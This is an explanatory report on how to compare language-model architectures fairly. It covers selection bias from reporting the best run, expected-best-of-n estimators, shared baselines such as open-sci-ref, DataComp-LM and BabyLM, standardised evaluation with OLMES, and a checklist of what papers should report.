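All these tests assume that researchers report every run. Suppose a new method has no effect at all, so that both the new and the old model score 85 on average with a standard deviation of 1.2. The team runs the old model once and the new one 20 times, then reports the new model's best score. For normally distributed scores, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

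85 + 1.87 × 1.2 = 87.2

On average, the paper reports a gain of 2.2 points even though the new method is no better than the old one. The old model has only a 1 in 21 chance of winning, or about 5%, because its single run would have to be the best of 21 equivalent runs. The ResNet-50 experiment closely matches this kind of calculation. The best of 100 runs should be 2.51 standard deviations, or 0.25 points, above the average, and the actual difference was 0.26 points.

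This can happen without anyone intending it. The 20 runs could differ only in their seeds, or in small changes that the team tried while developing the method. Choosing the best run on a development set and reporting its test score reduces the false gain but doesn't always remove it. If development and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 across runs and vary by the same amount, about 1.1 of the 2.2 points remain. Part of that may be a real advantage of the chosen model, which would benefit anyone who downloads it, but another team that trains the same architecture shouldn't expect to get it.

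### Expected performance after *n* trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how good the best result would typically be after any given number of trials. Researchers who have tried many random hyperparameter settings already have the data they need. If *V* is the validation score of one random trial, the expected best of *n* trials is

E[best of *n*] = Σ *v* × (P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(*V* < *v*)ⁿ)

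The sum is over the observed scores *v*. All *n* trials score at most *v* with probability P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ, so the bracket is the probability that the best score is exactly *v*. With three observed scores of 80, 82 and 84, the probabilities for the best of two trials are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the expected best score is 82.9, compared with 82 for a single trial.

Plotting this value for each *n* shows whether a ranking depends on the amount of tuning. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of a simple logistic regression and a neural network for classifying film reviews. The logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about 10 trials, but the neural network overtook it with more. Reporting only the final scores would have hidden this reversal.

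*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the formula is biased towards low values. In the small example, this happens because the formula lets the same trial count twice. Averaging over the three pairs of different trials gives 83.3 instead of 82.9. However, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. An estimator with a small bias can be more useful than an unbiased one that varies more from sample to sample.

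The method can also roughly estimate how much tuning a paper left unreported. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues needed 55 random trials of BiDAF, an older question-answering model, before the expected best score matched the published one. Those trials took about 18 days on a graphics processor. The original paper didn't report how its developers chose the settings, so they may have run a long search or made good guesses from experience. Of 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% gave the number of tuning trials, and only 10% reported the distribution of scores. In the other papers, readers could not tell how much of a gain came from picking the best result.

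## Shared baselines and what a paper should report

Few papers state how many tuning trials the team ran, though doing so takes only one sentence. In January 2020, Aßenmacher and Heumann listed what papers on pretrained language models should report and checked a handful of influential papers against the list. All of them described the architecture, and most gave the number of parameters and the hardware, but none gave the time spent on tuning.

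A single missing detail can make it hard to compare two models' training compute. Aßenmacher and Heumann estimated each model's compute by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the days of training and the share of that speed the training used, which they assumed to be one third. For the larger BERT model, this gives either 3.84 or 8.96 petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs), because Devlin and colleagues did not specify which generation of chip they used. The estimate for XLNet is 44.8 petaflop/s-days, which is either 5 or about 12 times as much as BERT.

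Aßenmacher and Heumann wanted claims that a model is superior to state the text and training time behind the result. They also called for a standard measure of compute and for judging scores in relation to model size. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture and a better recipe, shows why the amount of text should be reported. It led the larger BERT model by 5.2 points on GLUE's development sets when trained on 160 gigabytes of text, but by 3.8 points when trained on 16 gigabytes, which is close to BERT's 13.

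Disclosure tells readers that two models differ in several ways, but not how much each difference matters. Nityasya and colleagues, who retrained BERT, GPT and ELMo under matched conditions, therefore also recommended more experiments:

- Developers should train a version of each new model on a standard public corpus, even if their best version uses private text. These corpora should come in several sizes, because the best method for a little text may not be the best for a lot.
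- They should tune the baseline as carefully as the new model, and give it any improvement that would help both.
- They should run as many ablations as they can afford.
- They should list engineering improvements separately from the main idea, so that each gets its own credit.

The main drawback of fair comparisons is the extra compute they need. A team that used to tune only its own method will roughly double its tuning budget. Removing each of five ingredients in turn takes 6 runs, including the full version, while testing every combination takes 2⁵ = 32. Removing one at a time can miss interactions, as it would have with SMART's two components on RTE. Nityasya and colleagues used 8,700 GPU-hours of pretraining, about as much as ten BERTs, to retrain and compare three models that were already five years old. They don't expect every paper that introduces a model to include such work. They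 would rather see other papers do it soon afterwards, and they ask reviewers to reward those papers even when the experiments are small.

### Open reference models

When a team releases a good baseline, other teams don't have to train their own. *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes baseline Transformers with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on nine text collections for up to 1 trillion tokens. The tokenizer, architecture and training procedure stay the same across collections. The team released the models with their intermediate checkpoints, logs and code. Anyone with a new architecture can train it on one of these collections and compare it with the existing run. Reusing the baseline run with 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens saves about 5,700 GPU-hours.

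A shared baseline has to be strong, or new designs will look better than they are. Nezhurina and colleagues compared their baselines with older reference models of the same size from the company Hugging Face. Among models trained on the FineWeb-Edu collection, theirs averaged 56.7 on 11 tasks and the older one 54.1, and among those trained on C4, the averages were 54.8 and 50.6. The older models scored lower even though they had trained on 17% more tokens. A new design would therefore have appeared to improve on its baseline by 2.6 to 4.2 points more if it had been compared with the older models.

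The results hold only under the shared protocol. Nezhurina and colleagues warn that "holding a component fixed does not make it neutral." The tokenizer may handle some languages or formats more efficiently than others. The recipe may suit C4 and FineWeb-Edu best, because the researchers chose it using 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on those collections. They deliberately didn't retune it for each collection, so that differences in tuning effort wouldn't affect the comparison. A new architecture trained with this recipe might score well below its best.

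Rankings can also change with model size. Six established collections kept nearly the same order at every size, but MixtureVitae, a newer collection, rose from eighth of nine at 0.13 billion parameters to fourth at 1.7 billion. Several open-sci-ref researchers also helped build MixtureVitae, but they report a weakness in this result. At the largest size, MixtureVitae nearly ties with FineWeb-Edu only because of MMLU and CommonsenseQA, two tasks that seem to reward instruction-like training text. On the other nine tasks, FineWeb-Edu leads by 64 to 59. Without CommonsenseQA, MixtureVitae falls to seventh.

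The project's first version appeared as a workshop paper in 2026, so it has had little time to spread. The ArchSpace procedure by Wang and colleagues also provides shared baselines for new architectures and allows more retuning.

### Fixing the recipe, the amount of text or the test

Another shared project, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), fixes the network and the recipe at each of five scales and lets participants change only the training text. Participants either filter a pool of web pages totalling 240 trillion tokens or mix pages from it with other sources. They then train a model on their dataset with the standard code, and the model's results on 53 tasks serve as the dataset's score.

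This design revealed an interaction that would be hard to see in published models. Developers often add Wikipedia, books and code to web text because they consider them high-quality sources. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, adding them raised the main score by 2.2 points when the web text was C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the web text was the team's own, more carefully filtered collection. Scores from small runs also predicted those from large runs well. Across ten ways of selecting text, the correlation with scores at 7 billion parameters was 0.84 for models with 412 million parameters and 0.96 for those with 1.4 billion. The team acknowledged that it could not sufficiently study variation between runs.

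The project has clearly influenced how developers build datasets. Li and colleagues name Nemotron-CC, WebOrganizer and Olmo 2 as later work that built on their benchmark or filtering methods, and their collection is one of the nine in open-sci-ref. These examples don't show how many teams use the fixed recipe to compare datasets. The project's best-known result also didn't follow its own protocol. The final 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.6 points higher on MMLU than MAP-Neo, an earlier model with public training data, but the two models differed in more than their training text.

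BabyLM, an annual contest, limits the amount of text instead. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at 10 million or 100 million words for the two main English tracks. Models may process up to ten times that many words, counting repeats. The organisers introduced the limit on repeats in 2025 because the 2024 contest had shown that entries with more compute tended to do better. They don't limit compute itself, partly because having to calculate it could deter entrants. They admit that well-funded groups can still afford more tuning, but expect others to reuse the resulting recipes.

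*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, a study based on the 2026 contest, points out that these rules leave many choices open, including the content of the text, the vocabulary, the architecture, the learning rate and the batch size. The leaderboard therefore ranks whole systems. Under the rules, if a student learns from a teacher's output probabilities, all the words the teacher trained on count towards the student's limit. If the teacher only writes text for the student, just the words it writes count, and the organisers' list of permitted teachers can include models with no limit on their training.

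Researchers who want to test one component still need a matched baseline, and the organisers supply some. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) tests a method in which the model learns how to divide words into pieces. Adding it to GPT-2 raised the average score on six tasks from 50.6 (the organisers' baseline) to 50.8. Adding it to DeBERTa raised the average from 49.4 to 53.7, but the researchers had to train that baseline themselves. The method may suit DeBERTa better, or the organisers may have tuned their baseline more thoroughly than the researchers tuned theirs.

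BabyLM is in its fourth year, and its format has spread. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a Chinese version with a standard corpus and hidden final tasks, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) tests a new architecture under the contest's rules.

Standardising the test takes much less compute, because nobody has to train anything. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published scores on ARC-Challenge and found that the gap between two models could depend on who had tested them. Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by 0.8 points on one leaderboard (60.2 to 59.4) and by 11 points on Meta's own information page for Llama 3 (78.6 to 67.6). The leaderboard had used cloze evaluation, which doesn't show the model the answer options, while Meta had listed them in the prompt.

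Even within cloze evaluation, the scoring rule can change which answer counts as the model's choice. A longer answer usually has a lower probability, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Suppose a model gives "gas" a log-probability of −4 and "liquid iron" −6. "Gas" has the higher raw score, but dividing each score by the answer's number of characters gives −1.33 and −0.55, so "liquid iron" wins.

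OLMES specifies such a rule for each of ten tasks, along with the prompt wording and five worked examples. It tests each model in both formats and uses the better score. This is fair to small models that can't yet handle lettered options, but a model that was trained on that format keeps its advantage.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) used the standard to compare its model with Olmo 2. The Olmo 2 report had left out five of the ten tasks, so *OPEN-1B* tested the public Olmo 2 model directly, and the resulting MMLU score matched the published 26.9. Other recent projects still use their own settings. For ARC-Challenge, open-sci-ref gives the model ten worked examples, OLMES gives five, and the study of NeuronSpark, a 2026 model, gives none.

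### When nobody retrains the rival

Many papers compare a new model with older ones that were downloaded. *NeuronSpark* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a spiking neural network, whose units build up a charge and fire when it passes a threshold, somewhat like nerve cells. The 1.16-billion-parameter model averaged 40.0 on eight tasks after a reported 2.1 billion training tokens. A copy of Pythia, a Transformer of similar size, averaged 33.2 after the same number of tokens.

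Tang and colleagues are unusually clear about what they matched. They chose public models of similar size with similar amounts of training, and tested them on the same tasks with the same program and scoring rules. They could not match the tokenizer, the text or its order, the context length, the optimizer's schedule, the maturity of the software or the compute. They also trained their model only once. They conclude that their comparison of architectures is not fully controlled.

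Two of the differences probably favour NeuronSpark. The Pythia checkpoint came from less than 1% of the way through a 300-billion-token run, long before its learning rate was due to fall. And BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, contributes 2.6 points to the 6.8-point lead. Pythia scored 39.2% on it, worse than chance, which suggests that it mostly gave the less common answer. Without BoolQ, the lead is 4.9 points.

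The team's reason for not training its own Transformer was the compute required. One NeuronSpark run took about 2,700 hours on H100 graphics processors, and the team estimated that a controlled comparison of three architectures would need several thousand more. But this estimate assumes that every architecture trains as slowly as the spiking model. A Transformer with 1.16 billion parameters needs roughly 6 × 1.16 × 10⁹ × 2.1 × 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for the same number of tokens. That is less than the smallest DataComp-LM run, which takes 26 H100-hours. Training the Transformer, the most useful missing experiment, would therefore have added about 1% to the H100-hours used.

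This estimate assumes that the token count of 2.1 billion is right, but the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports a batch size of about 1 million tokens and a training log of 479,000 steps, which together imply about 500 billion tokens. Each logged step may be only a small part of a batch, and the long training time also makes 2.1 billion more likely. If 500 billion were correct, the early Pythia checkpoint would be the wrong comparison, and training the Transformer control would take around 4,000 H100-hours. The paper could have settled the question by stating the total number of optimizer updates.

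Outsiders can't run the missing experiment on closed commercial models. They can rank the products by testing them on the same questions, with the same tools and limits, and recording the version and date. That is enough for a customer choosing between them, but it can't show which method caused one model's lead, because the companies may differ in model size, training text, tuning and undisclosed distillation. Adding more benchmarks doesn't help, because those differences remain in every comparison.

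Nityasya and colleagues expected commercial developers to ignore most of their advice and hoped that open models would supply the evidence instead. A company could still follow some of the advice without revealing its main product. It could train a small version of its new design and a tuned baseline on a public corpus, then release both models. If it published only the scores from a private experiment, readers would have to trust that it had matched the two models' training conditions.

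### Objections to standard recipes

Standard corpora and recipes become outdated as the world changes, training methods improve and tests become too easy for newer models. Corpora can also become unavailable. By 2020, nobody could download the book collection used for BERT. Nityasya and colleagues therefore want new standard corpora at regular intervals. The organisers of BabyLM already base new baselines on the previous year's winners, and in 2026 they replaced their corpus after researchers found hateful text in it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a test suite with 43 tasks, more than four times as many as its predecessor, including four benchmarks held back to guard against overfitting. Each update makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, so it would help to run at least one old baseline under the new rules. This takes little compute when only the test changes, but requires retraining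 when the corpus does.

A more serious objection is that standard recipes favour established designs. Developers tune them on ordinary Transformers, and some new designs can't follow them at all. For example, a model that learns its own way of dividing words can't use open-sci-ref's fixed tokenizer. BabyLM counts words instead of tokens, so it can include such a model. The best answer is to report one result with the standard recipe unchanged and another after giving both designs the same compute for retuning. If the new design wins only after retuning, the result is still useful because it shows other developers what they will have to change.

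Small groups may also struggle to meet these standards. The cost depends heavily on the scale:

| One training run | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM, 0.4 billion parameters | 8.2 billion | 26 (H100) |
| DataComp-LM, 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 (H100) |
| DataComp-LM, 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 7,300 (H100) |
| open-sci-ref, 0.13 billion | 50 billion | 158 (A100, an older processor) |
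| open-sci-ref, 1.7 billion | 1 trillion | 19,164 (A100) |

A university group could afford several of the smallest runs but not the largest. Reviewers who demanded matched experiments at 7 billion parameters would exclude most such groups. It is more reasonable to ask for a matched comparison at a size the authors can afford, and for a claim limited to that size. Released baselines help small groups most, since they halve the number of models a group has to train. Tuning is harder to share, and a company can try hundreds of settings for its new method, so it should report how many it tried.

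### A reporting checklist

The invented example from the beginning of the report had an old model that scored 86 with a plain recipe and a new one that scored 90 with distillation and adversarial fine-tuning. Suppose the new model's developers want to claim that its architecture is better. Their paper should report the following:

| Item | What to report in this example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A gain from the architecture, not just a higher score for the whole system |
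| Models | The layers, attention mechanism and parameter count of both |
| Text | The corpus, the tokens each model processed, and any benchmark-like material |
| Added techniques | The teacher and what the student imitated; the settings for adversarial fine-tuning |
| Matched scores | Plain recipe: 86 (old) and 87 (new). Richer recipe: 88 (old) and 90 (new) |
| Tuning | The search range, number of trials and compute for each architecture and recipe |
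| Total compute | The final runs, the tuning, the abandoned runs and the teacher's share |
| Test | The version of the benchmark, the input format, the scoring rule and how they chose the checkpoint |
| Variation | Every run's score, for example from five independently trained models per combination |

With five independent runs per combination and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(0.3²/5 + 0.3²/5) = 0.19. The architecture's gains of 1 and 2 points would both be well supported. The interaction, which is the 1-point difference between those gains, would have a standard error of 0.27, so it would probably be real too. The developers could then write that, on this benchmark and after pretraining on this corpus, the new architecture adds 1 point with plain fine-tuning and 2 points with the two techniques.

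If they can't do all of these runs, and they used both techniques only in fine-tuning, they should at least fine-tune their finished model with the plain recipe. That gives the score of 87 without new pretraining. They could then report that the architecture adds 1 point under the plain recipe and the techniques add 3 points on the new model, and say that they don't know how much the techniques would help the old model. With only the two original scores, they can report that their system beats the old one by 4 points and that they have not separated the causes.
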